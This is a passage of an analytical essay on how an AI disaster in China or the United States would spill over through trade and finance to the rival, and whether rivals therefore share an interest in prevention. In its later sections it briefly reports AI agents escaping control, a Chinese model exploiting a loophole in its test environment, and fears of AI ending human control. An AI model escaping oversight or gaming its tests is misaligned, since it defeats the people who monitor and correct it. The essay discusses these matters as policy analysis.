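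**Competitors** in other countries could gain. In the long-run model, electronics and textile makers expand, mostly in advanced economies, when output falls in the parts of the large emerging economies that supply world industry.

How much other countries could gain depends on the stage of the disaster. *China now makes up a record 40% of all global container exports* (Rogelberg, 2026) shows how large a gap China would leave. If Chinese exports fell in proportion to output, other countries would have to ship 40 percent more containers during the first three weeks to fill the gap, which is impossible. Later, they would need to ship about 5 percent more. A Mexican factory with spare machines could manage that increase, unless the machines needed Chinese parts.

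### Stockpiles, second suppliers and reserves

A stockpile of cheap, critical parts costs very little compared with the output it protects. In the earlier car example, one day's supply of sensors costs $5,000, and one day's cars are worth $30 million. Suppose that storage, interest and waste cost 10 percent of a stock's value each year (an invented figure). Holding one more day's sensors then costs $500 a year. If all the lost sales count as a loss, the extra stock is worth holding when the chance of a stoppage is above 1 in 60,000 a year.

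But the firm that makes the brake controllers, and would have to hold the sensors, loses only $200,000 of sales a day. The stock is worth holding for that firm only if the chance of a disaster is above 1 in 400 a year. A chance of 1 in 1,000 a year would justify the stock for the industry as a whole but not for the firm that has to buy it. The carmaker could pay for the stock, or a government could require it.

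Choosing which parts to stockpile would be hard. A carmaker may not know who supplies its suppliers, and chips stored for a model become worthless if that model is discontinued. Stockpiles also would not help a furniture factory in Vietnam whose American customers have stopped ordering.

That factory needs other customers. After the tariff increases of 2025, Chinese exporters found them quite quickly, according to IMF analysis in IANS's *IMF flags impact of US-China tariff war* (2026). Within a year, their sales of the affected products to other countries rose by an amount equal to 52 percent of the trade at risk. Some of that growth would have happened anyway, so the IMF attributes 39 percent to the tariffs. For American exporters that lost Chinese customers, the corresponding figure was only 7 percent.

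Finding new buyers also costs money. McKinsey Global Institute found that Chinese exporters of consumer goods cut their prices by an average of 8 percent to sell in new markets. Finding buyers would be harder after an AI disaster in the United States. The tariffs mostly moved American spending from one foreign supplier to another, so a Vietnamese firm that sold more to the United States might sell less to Europe and leave room there for a Chinese rival. A disaster would reduce total American spending, and every exporter would be looking for new customers at the same time.

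Countries that already sold to many markets seem to have coped better with the tariffs. A separate World Bank post found that export orders were growing in nearly 30 percent of countries with diversified exports at the end of 2025, compared with 18 percent of those with more concentrated exports. This evidence is modest because the diversified countries may have had other advantages, and orders were still not growing in most of them. The evidence is less encouraging for buyers, since French firms that bought from several countries fared no better during China's lockdown than those that didn't.

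Reserves of foreign currency would help a government pay for food and fuel and repay dollar debts when nobody would lend to it, but they couldn't restart a factory. A disaster in the United States might put Treasuries held at the New York Fed out of reach, so holding some reserves in euros or in gold stored at home would be safer. The countries that need reserves most can usually least afford to build them up.

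### How far have the United States and China decoupled?

Decoupling, the deliberate reduction of ties between rivals, is a more drastic form of protection. The United States and China have been trying it since 2018, and direct trade between them has fallen sharply. *China's Share of U.S. Imports Has Plunged* (2026), from the Stanford University research centre SCCEI, reports that China's share of American imports fell from 21 percent in 2017 to 8 percent in late 2025, about the same as when China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. McKinsey found a further fall of 2.7 percentage points in data for January to May 2026.

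Estimates of the most recent fall vary because they cover different months and flows:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| US imports from China, 2025 | −29% |
| Chinese exports to the US, February 2025 to January 2026 | −22% |
| US exports to China, February 2025 to January 2026 | −25% |

The first figure comes from a World Trade Organization text on eTrade for all, and the other two are the IMF figures reported by IANS. By January 2026, each country's total exports were within about one percentage point of their pre-tariff path, because both sold more to other countries. Asia took about half of the redirected trade and the European Union nearly a fifth.

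Alfaro and Chor (2025), in *An Anatomy of the Great Reallocation in US Supply Chain Trade*, conclude that the United States has decoupled from China but not from the rest of the world. Vietnam, Mexico and Taiwan made up for much of the decline in imports from China, and nearly all the new trade went to countries that were already among America's 20 largest suppliers.

Some of this trade still depends on China. Suppose a Vietnamese factory assembles a $500 computer from $300 of Chinese parts and sells it to an American shop. Trade statistics record $500 of imports from Vietnam and nothing from China. A better measure, value added, counts the $300 as coming from China.

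Measured by value added, China's share of American imports barely changed between 2017 and 2022, falling from 15.7 to 15.3 percent, while its direct share fell from 21 to 16 percent, SCCEI reports. Direct imports from China have halved since then, so the value-added share has probably fallen further, though nobody yet knows how far. China's share of American imports of rare earths, base metals and drug ingredients rose.

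*The New Geography of America's China Dependence* (Hu and Lai, 2026) argues that the United States has rerouted and hidden its dependence on China rather than ended it. *Transshipment Crackdowns Won't Fix the U.S.-China Trade Imbalance* (Grant-Chapman, 2026) disputes the White House's claim that Chinese firms are mainly sending goods through other countries to avoid tariffs.

A factory in Vietnam that assembles Chinese parts would have to stop if the parts stopped arriving. But it would be in a better position than a warehouse that only relabels Chinese goods, because it could look for parts elsewhere. American firms have been preparing for this kind of switch. By 2024 the move away from China had spread to products whose suppliers are difficult to replace, and firms' quick response to the 2025 tariffs suggests that many had already arranged alternatives.

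Meanwhile, other countries have become more dependent on China. *A New Era of Chinese Mercantilism* (Brooks, 2026) describes soaring Chinese exports to some of the world's poorest countries, especially in Africa, and suggests that China is trying to reduce its exposure to the United States. Brooks is openly hostile to the Chinese government, but the trade figures support this account. A disaster in China would now leave fewer American shops and more African ones short of goods than it would have before.

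### Would bringing production home help?

Less trade means less spillover. When Abdel-Latif and Popescu ran their model with the trade links of 2001 to 2003 instead of those of 2017 to 2019, the three-year spillover rate from a Chinese supply shock fell from 0.4 to 0.19 in advanced economies and from 0.39 to 0.15 in emerging ones. The United States has already cut China's share of its imports to the 2001 to 2003 level, but China's share of the rest of the world's imports has risen.

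Bringing production home also makes a country more dependent on its own suppliers. Bonadio, Huo and colleagues also ran their model of the 2020 lockdowns for a world with no international trade. Output fell by about as much as it did with trade, because firms that no longer used foreign inputs relied on domestic ones, which the lockdowns also disrupted. A self-sufficient France would be much safer than it is today in an AI disaster confined to China, but worse off in one confined to France, because it would have no foreign suppliers to turn to.

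The table reruns the central estimate with lower spillover rates. All the reductions are assumptions.

| What changes | Rate, disaster in China | External share | Rate, disaster in the US | External share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.25 | 55% | 0.4 | 54% |
| The rival halves its exposure, and everyone else's rises by a tenth | 0.23 | 53% | 0.39 | 53% |
| Trade spillovers halve everywhere | 0.15 | 43% | 0.3 | 47% |
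| All spillovers halve everywhere | 0.125 | 38% | 0.2 | 37% |

If only the United States and China decoupled, a disaster in one would do less harm to the other, but the total loss would hardly change. If the whole world halved its trade spillovers, more than two fifths of the loss would still fall abroad. For a disaster in the United States, about half of the spillover comes through finance, which moving factories would not affect. To reduce the share of the loss that falls abroad to a tenth, other countries would have to cut the spillover rate to about 0.02 for China or 0.04 for the United States, less than a tenth of the central figures.

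Large-scale decoupling is also very expensive. IMF economists writing for the Japan Economic Foundation modelled a split between China and the OECD's mostly rich members. World output falls by 1.8 percent if the two sides move trade away from each other, and by 4.5 percent if they bring production home. At 2026 output, that is about $2.3 trillion or $5.8 trillion a year if the loss persists.

Halving trade spillovers everywhere would save other countries about $1 trillion in either disaster. Decoupling at these prices would therefore cost more than it saved even if such a disaster happened every year. Governments have other reasons to decouple, such as keeping military technology or a means of blackmail from a rival. A policy limited to a few chokepoints would also cost much less. Abdel-Latif and colleagues recommend building up buffers and diversifying suppliers and customers, and warn against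 protectionism. For the sensor in the car, that could mean a few more weeks of stock and an approved second supplier whose own parts come from a different country.

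## Would a rival have reason to treat the disaster as its own problem?

Since neither stockpiles nor decoupling would spare a rival most of its losses, it might do better to help prevent the disaster. The argument for this has four steps:

1. An AI disaster confined to one great power would still impose large losses on its rival.
2. The rival could not avoid those losses cheaply.
3. The losses would outweigh any advantage the rival got from the other country's weakness.
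4. Preventing the disaster is therefore in the rival's interest.

A loss of 2 to 4 percent of a year's output would be as bad as a serious recession, so the estimates support step 1. Step 2 holds for most of the damage. Step 3 is doubtful, since the country of origin would lose far more than the rival. Step 4 also holds only if the rival can reduce the risk at a reasonable price. For example, Americans would lose money if a huge earthquake hit Shanghai, but they can't prevent one.

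### Three meanings of "shared"

People who call an AI disaster a shared problem could mean any of three things:

- Everyone loses something.
- Everyone loses about equally.
- Everyone gains by helping to prevent it.

In both reference cases, nearly everyone would lose something, although a few competitors would pick up business. But the average foreign economy would lose only a quarter to two fifths as large a share of its output as the country of origin.

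A rival country can have an interest in preventing the disaster even if it would lose much less than the country where it happens. If a fire destroys one half of a semi-detached house and fills the other half with smoke, the second family loses less, but it would still gladly have paid for its neighbours' smoke alarm. Whether a rival government would feel the same way depends on how much it would have to spend on prevention and whether it would secretly welcome the damage to the other country.

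### Poorer, but stronger than the other side

Suppose the country of origin loses 10 percent of its output and the rival loses 2 percent. The rival's output relative to the other country's is then 0.98 ÷ 0.90 = 1.09 times what it was, a relative gain of about 9 percent. In dollars, using the IMF's forecasts for 2026:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Disaster in China** | | |
| Chinese output | $21.5 trillion | $19.4 trillion |
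| US output | $32.6 trillion | $31.9 trillion |
| US output as a share of China's | 152% | 165% |
| **Disaster in the United States** | | |
| US output | $32.6 trillion | $29.3 trillion |
| Chinese output | $21.5 trillion | $21.1 trillion |
| Chinese output as a share of America's | 66% | 72% |

If China's economy normally grew 2.5 percentage points a year faster than America's, it would need about three and a half years to gain as much ground. A higher spillover rate wouldn't change the rival's relative gain much. If the rival lost 4 percent, the gain would still be about 7 percent, and it would disappear only if the rival also lost 10 percent.

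The rival would gain only on the country of origin, and that gain would fade as the country recovered. The rival would be no stronger relative to India, Japan and the European Union, which would have lost roughly as much as it did.

The rival might care more about its position in AI than about lost output. The country of origin would have shut down much of its computing. President Trump said in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). A leader who believed Trump's claim might be willing to give up 2 percent of a year's output for a lasting lead.

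But the economist Kenneth Rogoff, formerly of the IMF, argues in *Kenneth Rogoff warns that the quest for AI dominance is driving governments* (2026) that China has repeatedly copied or stolen American breakthroughs, which is a reason to doubt that any lead would last. The rival would also be leading in a technology that had just wrecked a great power, while investors were selling AI shares and its own citizens wanted to know whether the same could happen to them.

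### When do states care about relative gains?

In 1988 the political scientist Joseph Grieco argued that a state will often refuse a deal that would make it richer if its partner would gain more. No world government protects states from each other, so each has to worry about what a stronger partner might do later. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, discusses the formula that Grieco proposed for this:

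value to a state = its own gain − *k* × (the other state's gain − its own gain)

The number *k* measures how sensitive the state is to the gap between its partner's gain and its own. In Lieshout's example, a state would gain 25 units from a deal and its partner would gain 60. If *k* is 0.7, the deal is worth 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, and the state barely accepts. If *k* is 0.75, it refuses.

Grieco was writing about gains from cooperation, but the formula also works for losses. If the rival loses 2 percent and the country of origin loses 10 percent, the disaster is worth −2 + 8*k* to the rival. A rival that cares only about its own wealth has a *k* of zero, so the disaster is worth −2 to it. A rival with a *k* of 0.25 is indifferent, and one with a higher *k* is better off with the disaster. If the rival lost 4 percent instead, *k* would have to exceed 0.67 for it to be better off.

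So step 3 is true only for a rival that worries little about relative gains. There is no agreed way to measure this concern, *k*. A government that would quietly welcome a disaster might also never do anything to cause one.

Lieshout objects that Grieco ignores what happens to a state if it doesn't cooperate. A state facing destruction by a common enemy will accept an ally that gains more from the alliance than it does. A bounded loss of control would not destroy the rival, but nobody can know beforehand that a loss of control will stay bounded or stay in one country. Suppose 1 disaster in 20 spread and cost each country half of a year's output, while the other 19 each cost the rival 2 percent through trade and finance. The rival's expected loss would be 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 50 = 4.4 percent of a year's output. The small chance that the AI system itself crosses the border would account for 2.5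 percentage points of that loss, compared with 1.9 from the disasters that don't spread.

Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, uses a simple game-theoretic model to link governments' sensitivity to relative gains to the constraints they face. If fighting would bring only small losses, a state that pulls ahead can use its advantage to attack later, so its neighbour has to care about the gap. The advantage is hard to use if fighting would bring very heavy losses, and the neighbour can then think about its own wealth. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a political scientist's blog post, interprets Powell's later work to mean that scholars had confused cause and effect, because concern for relative gains results from how threatened a state feels and so can rise and fall.

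Because China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, an all-out war would be ruinous and a 9 percent relative gain would be hard to exploit. But a temporary weakness on one side could decide a limited war over Taiwan. By Powell's reasoning, the same disaster would look more like a common problem in a calm year than during a Taiwan crisis.

Snidal's *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) finds that concern for relative gains can block cooperation between two states but has much less effect when there are more. When there are only two states, anything one loses is an advantage to the other, but when there are many, a state that passes up a profitable deal to hold back one rival falls behind all the others.

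In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco replied that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid answering the realist argument. Snidal defended the result with a further proof that didn't depend on the disputed assumptions. Even if Snidal is right, the result is only mildly reassuring for AI, because two countries are well ahead of everyone else.

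The 2008 financial crisis offers one piece of evidence about how rivals behave when the other side is in trouble. Henry Paulson, the US treasury secretary at the time, wrote in his memoir *On the Brink* (2010) that Russian officials had suggested to China that the two countries sell their bonds in Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac together. Both of these huge American mortgage companies were close to collapse, and a joint sale would have forced Washington into an expensive rescue. China refused. It owned roughly $500 billion of such bonds, many times as much as Russia, and would have been selling into a crash that it had helped to cause.

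Russia denied the story, and Paulson heard it from the Chinese, who had reason to want to look responsible. If it is true, China, which had a large stake in the American economy, protected it, while Russia, which had a small stake, saw an opportunity. But China only had to refuse to make a crisis worse, which required no sacrifice, and preventing a crisis usually requires one.

### What is prevention worth?

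If a disaster in China would cost the United States 2 percent of a $30 trillion economy, or $600 billion, then lowering the chance of that disaster by one percentage point, say from 5 to 4 percent, would be worth $6 billion to Americans. If 1 disaster in 20 also spread, as in the example above, the same reduction would be worth $13 billion. If the US government cared slightly about relative gains, with a *k* of 0.1, the $6 billion would shrink to $3.6 billion.

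Other countries would gain more than the United States:

| Who gains from a one-point cut in the chance of a disaster in China | Value |
|---|---|
| China | $22 billion |
| United States | $6 billion |
| All other countries | $21 billion |
| World | $49 billion |

China has $22 billion of its own at stake, which should already be enough to make it take the cheap precautions. American money would help only where China did not know how to protect itself, or where a precaution cost more than it was worth to China but less than it was worth to the world. Even then, the United States, Japan and Europe would each prefer that the others pay.

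There is no good estimate of what slowing down America's own AI programme would cost, but a rough one is possible. The four largest American cloud companies are investing about $740 billion in 2026. If a slowdown delayed all of it by a year, and the investment would have earned 10 percent, the cost would be $74 billion. At $6 billion per percentage point, reducing the spillover from China would justify that cost on its own only if the slowdown lowered the chance of a Chinese disaster by more than 12 percentage points.

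That seems very unlikely. An American slowdown would reduce the risk in China only indirectly, if Chinese companies felt less pressure to hurry or had fewer American advances to copy. They might instead speed up to take the lead. The $74 billion also leaves out any strategic harm to the United States from falling behind.

The risk of a disaster at home gives the United States a much better reason to slow down than spillover from China does. A domestic disaster would cost Americans 10 percent of their output, or $3 trillion, so lowering its probability by one percentage point is worth $30 billion. The slowdown would pay for itself if it lowered that probability by about 2.5 points. Including spillover from China would raise the benefit by only a fifth, even if the slowdown lowered the probability of a Chinese disaster just as much.

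If both countries slowed down by the same amount, neither would be at a strategic disadvantage, but it is difficult for each to check that the other has slowed down. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Jake Sullivan (2026), who was President Biden's national security adviser, points out that counting algorithms is harder than counting missiles. He recalls that it took more than a year of talks to get a one-sentence agreement with China on keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons.

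Spillover justifies cheap measures. A $60 million programme to share safety research or warnings about dangerous behaviour in AI models would be worth the cost to the United States if it lowered the chance of a Chinese disaster by 1 in 10,000.

A country may reject even an easy safety measure if it might help a rival's military. In the early 1990s, China asked the United States for help with permissive action links, the locks that stop people from arming a nuclear weapon without a code. The Clinton administration refused because it feared the technology would reveal too much about American weapons, even though an unauthorised Chinese launch could have killed millions of Americans. Safety research that makes an AI system more reliable could raise the same worry, since a more reliable system is also more useful.

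### Does trade restrain rivals?

The argument that an AI disaster in one country would also hurt its rivals is close to one that Norman Angell, a British journalist, made about invasion in *The Great Illusion* (1910). He claimed that conquest was no longer profitable because the wealth of modern countries depended on credit and trade. If a German army looted the Bank of England, Angell wrote, the panic would ruin German banks and merchants, and Germany would lose far more than the gold was worth.

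The obvious objection to Angell's argument is that Britain and Germany went to war four years later, although Britain was Germany's largest export market. Angell's defenders reply that his book called war futile, not impossible, and the First World War did leave both countries poorer. The reply is fair, but it makes the argument a weaker guide to what governments will do. A rival could have a strong economic reason to help prevent an AI disaster and still not act on it.

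Dale Copeland argues in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) that whether trade keeps the peace depends less on how much countries trade today than on how much their leaders expect to trade in future. Japan, for example, bought most of its oil from the United States until Washington cut off the supply in the summer of 1941. Japan's leaders then expected their economy and navy to run down within a couple of years, and they attacked in December.

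Critics object that this reverses the order of events, because the United States imposed the embargo in response to Japan's conquests in China and Indochina. Copeland traces those conquests partly to the tariffs of the early 1930s, which had convinced many Japanese that other empires would shut them out of markets and raw materials. Both accounts could be partly right, and a single case can't settle the question.

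If Copeland is right, trade figures overstate how much China would think it had to lose from an American disaster. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China for years, and China's leaders have little reason to expect those sales to return. A rival would have more reason to help if it expected trade to grow again after the recovery.

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argue that global networks tend to run through a few central points, and that a state that controls one of those points can cut others off or spy on them. In 2012, under pressure from the European Union and the United States, the SWIFT banking network disconnected Iranian banks, which made it very hard for Iran to get paid for its oil. American limits on chip exports and Chinese limits on rare earths work in a similar way.

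One objection is that such weapons lose their effect over time because the victims build substitutes. Farrell and Newman's argument still holds as long as substitutes take many years to build. Reuters' *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet to see frontier risks* (2026) reports that Huawei, China's main supplier of AI chips, still can't make enough AI computing equipment to meet Chinese demand.

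Another objection is that the weapon also hurts whoever uses it. The historian Nicholas Lambert argues in *Planning Armageddon* (2012) that Britain planned to wreck Germany's economy in 1914 by cutting it off from British banks, insurers and ships. The government soon backed down, as British merchants suffered and the United States protested. Other historians doubt that the plan was ever settled policy.

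Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, quoted by ABC News, says that China and the United States each want to ensure that the other "cannot establish a tech chokepoint over them". For governments that think like this, large spillover is a reason to reduce their dependence on the other country, and they may never consider preventing a disaster there.

### Who says an AI disaster would be a common problem?

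Many people say that the United States and China share an interest in preventing an AI disaster. Most of them expect the AI system, or something made with it, to cross the border. Very few base their argument on trade or finance.

Drexel and Kelley are the best-known American writers to warn specifically about an AI accident in China, in *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (2023). They compare such an accident to Chernobyl and fear new pathogens and cyberattacks that get out of control. Their one financial example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading briefly wiped out about $1 trillion of share value. They think China is the most likely place for an accident because officials there hide bad news, as they did for about four months during the SARS outbreak of 2002.

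Drexel and Kelley treat an AI disaster in China as an American problem, but they don't expect China to help much in preventing it. They want the United States to promote global safety standards, monitor foreign laboratories, make contingency plans and restrict the flow of dangerous technology to China. In *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, Drexel says China probably wouldn't follow shared norms without solid verification.

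Their claim that the danger is greatest in China has only partly held up. The best-documented escapes since then involved an American company's agents. But the public knows about those escapes because the companies disclosed them, and a Chinese company might not have.

Rogoff warns in a column that winning the AI race will matter little if it creates "hazards that no country can contain". The column is about AI systems that escape and models that spread to terrorists and rogue states. It does not make the economic argument, although Rogoff co-wrote a well-known history of financial crises and would be an obvious person to make it. The column mentions central banks only to say that the escaped models did not break into their computer systems.

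The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, published a similar appeal before the Beijing summit of May 2026. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe a trip to China to discuss the danger of losing control of AI, a risk they say neither country can manage alone. They say that common cause with China on such risks is "not a concession", which answers people who worry about relative gains. They don't mention economic spillover.

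In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) go furthest, fearing that an AI far cleverer than people could end human control everywhere. It would then hardly matter which country built it. They recommend that the United States improve safety both on its own and with China. Acting alone makes sense even for someone who rejects their more extreme fears, since Americans would get most of the benefit of preventing an American disaster.

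Yang (2026) notes in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* that Chinese models went from a small minority of traffic in February 2026 to a majority in September on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many models. American companies use Chinese models too, so a dangerous flaw in a popular one could cause trouble in the United States without anything escaping from China.

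Sullivan comes closest to making an economic argument, warning that AI-powered trading could crash markets as AI becomes central to banking. But this is one of several dangers Sullivan lists, along with bioweapons, accidental war and misaligned AI.

The economic argument has few prominent advocates because people who think an AI disaster would kill people in both countries don't need it, and those who think it would stay in one country probably wouldn't be swayed by a 2 percent loss. The argument is useful mainly for persuading officials who accept that a disaster could happen but assume that it would stop at the other country's border.

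Chinese officials and executives have questioned the American warnings but mostly haven't denied the danger. In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a global slowdown of AI and continued limits on chip sales to China. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, answered that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI. The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". But ABC News reports that the head of China's Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system to prevent AI risks.

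Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, suggested that American companies may perceive risks that Chinese companies cannot, because the Americans have so much more computing power. He concluded that Chinese developers may need to speed up until they can feel the risks too, while balancing progress against safety, Reuters reports. Speeding up to discover risks is alarming, and it may be unnecessary. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, notes that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, exploited a loophole in its test environment, according to an American security firm.

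Official Chinese documents express more concern about AI than the Foreign Ministry does. Thorbecke writes that the country's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, published in September, warns of a "self-accelerating trend" in AI and raises the possibility that it could exceed human control. CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, says China's position is that AI safety is a "global public good". A public good benefits everyone whether or not they paid for it, so this is almost the same as claiming that everyone gains by helping to prevent a disaster.

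The same Chinese writers suspect that safety rules could be used to hold China back. A deputy head of American studies at a leading state think tank argued in Global Times (2026) that avoiding an AI "Chernobyl moment" requires international cooperation, but that rules written by a few countries would become new technical barriers. Lee asks what cooperation on safety would look like while the United States restricts China's access to advanced chips. Nobody in Washington seems to have a good answer. The two sides largely agree that a disaster would be bad for both, but they disagree about whether proposed precautions are offered in good faith.

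### Is every large crisis then a shared one?

If a 2 percent loss abroad makes an AI disaster everyone's problem, then many other crises are everyone's problem too. At a spillover rate of 0.25, any recession that reduced Chinese output by 8 percent would cause the same loss abroad, including one caused by a property crash or an epidemic. Even a mild slowdown in China causes some loss in other countries. If a crisis is shared whenever everyone loses something, then nearly every large national crisis is shared, and a government learns very little from hearing one described that way.

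The claim that everyone gains by helping to prevent the crisis is harder to support, because it requires that outsiders be able to help for less than they expect to lose. Sometimes they can. When Mexico was about to run out of dollars in early 1995, the US government lent it more than $12 billion, partly to protect American jobs and keep migration down. Mexico repaid the loan early, and the United States earned more than $500 million in interest. By this test, Mexico's crisis was a shared one. A Chinese property crash would usually fail the test, since Americans can do little about how much Chinese developers borrow.

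An AI disaster falls between these two. Each country influences the other's risk by how hard it races to develop AI and by what it publishes or sells, and each knows things about dangerous AI behaviour that the other could use. But neither can inspect the other's laboratories, and Mexico, unlike a rival, was a friendly neighbour, and it had asked for help.

The objection does hold against the claim that the economic argument makes AI special. A 10 percent fall in Chinese output would stop the same factories abroad whether AI or an earthquake caused it. An AI disaster is different because its cause might spread, and because the rival's own conduct can make the disaster more or less likely.
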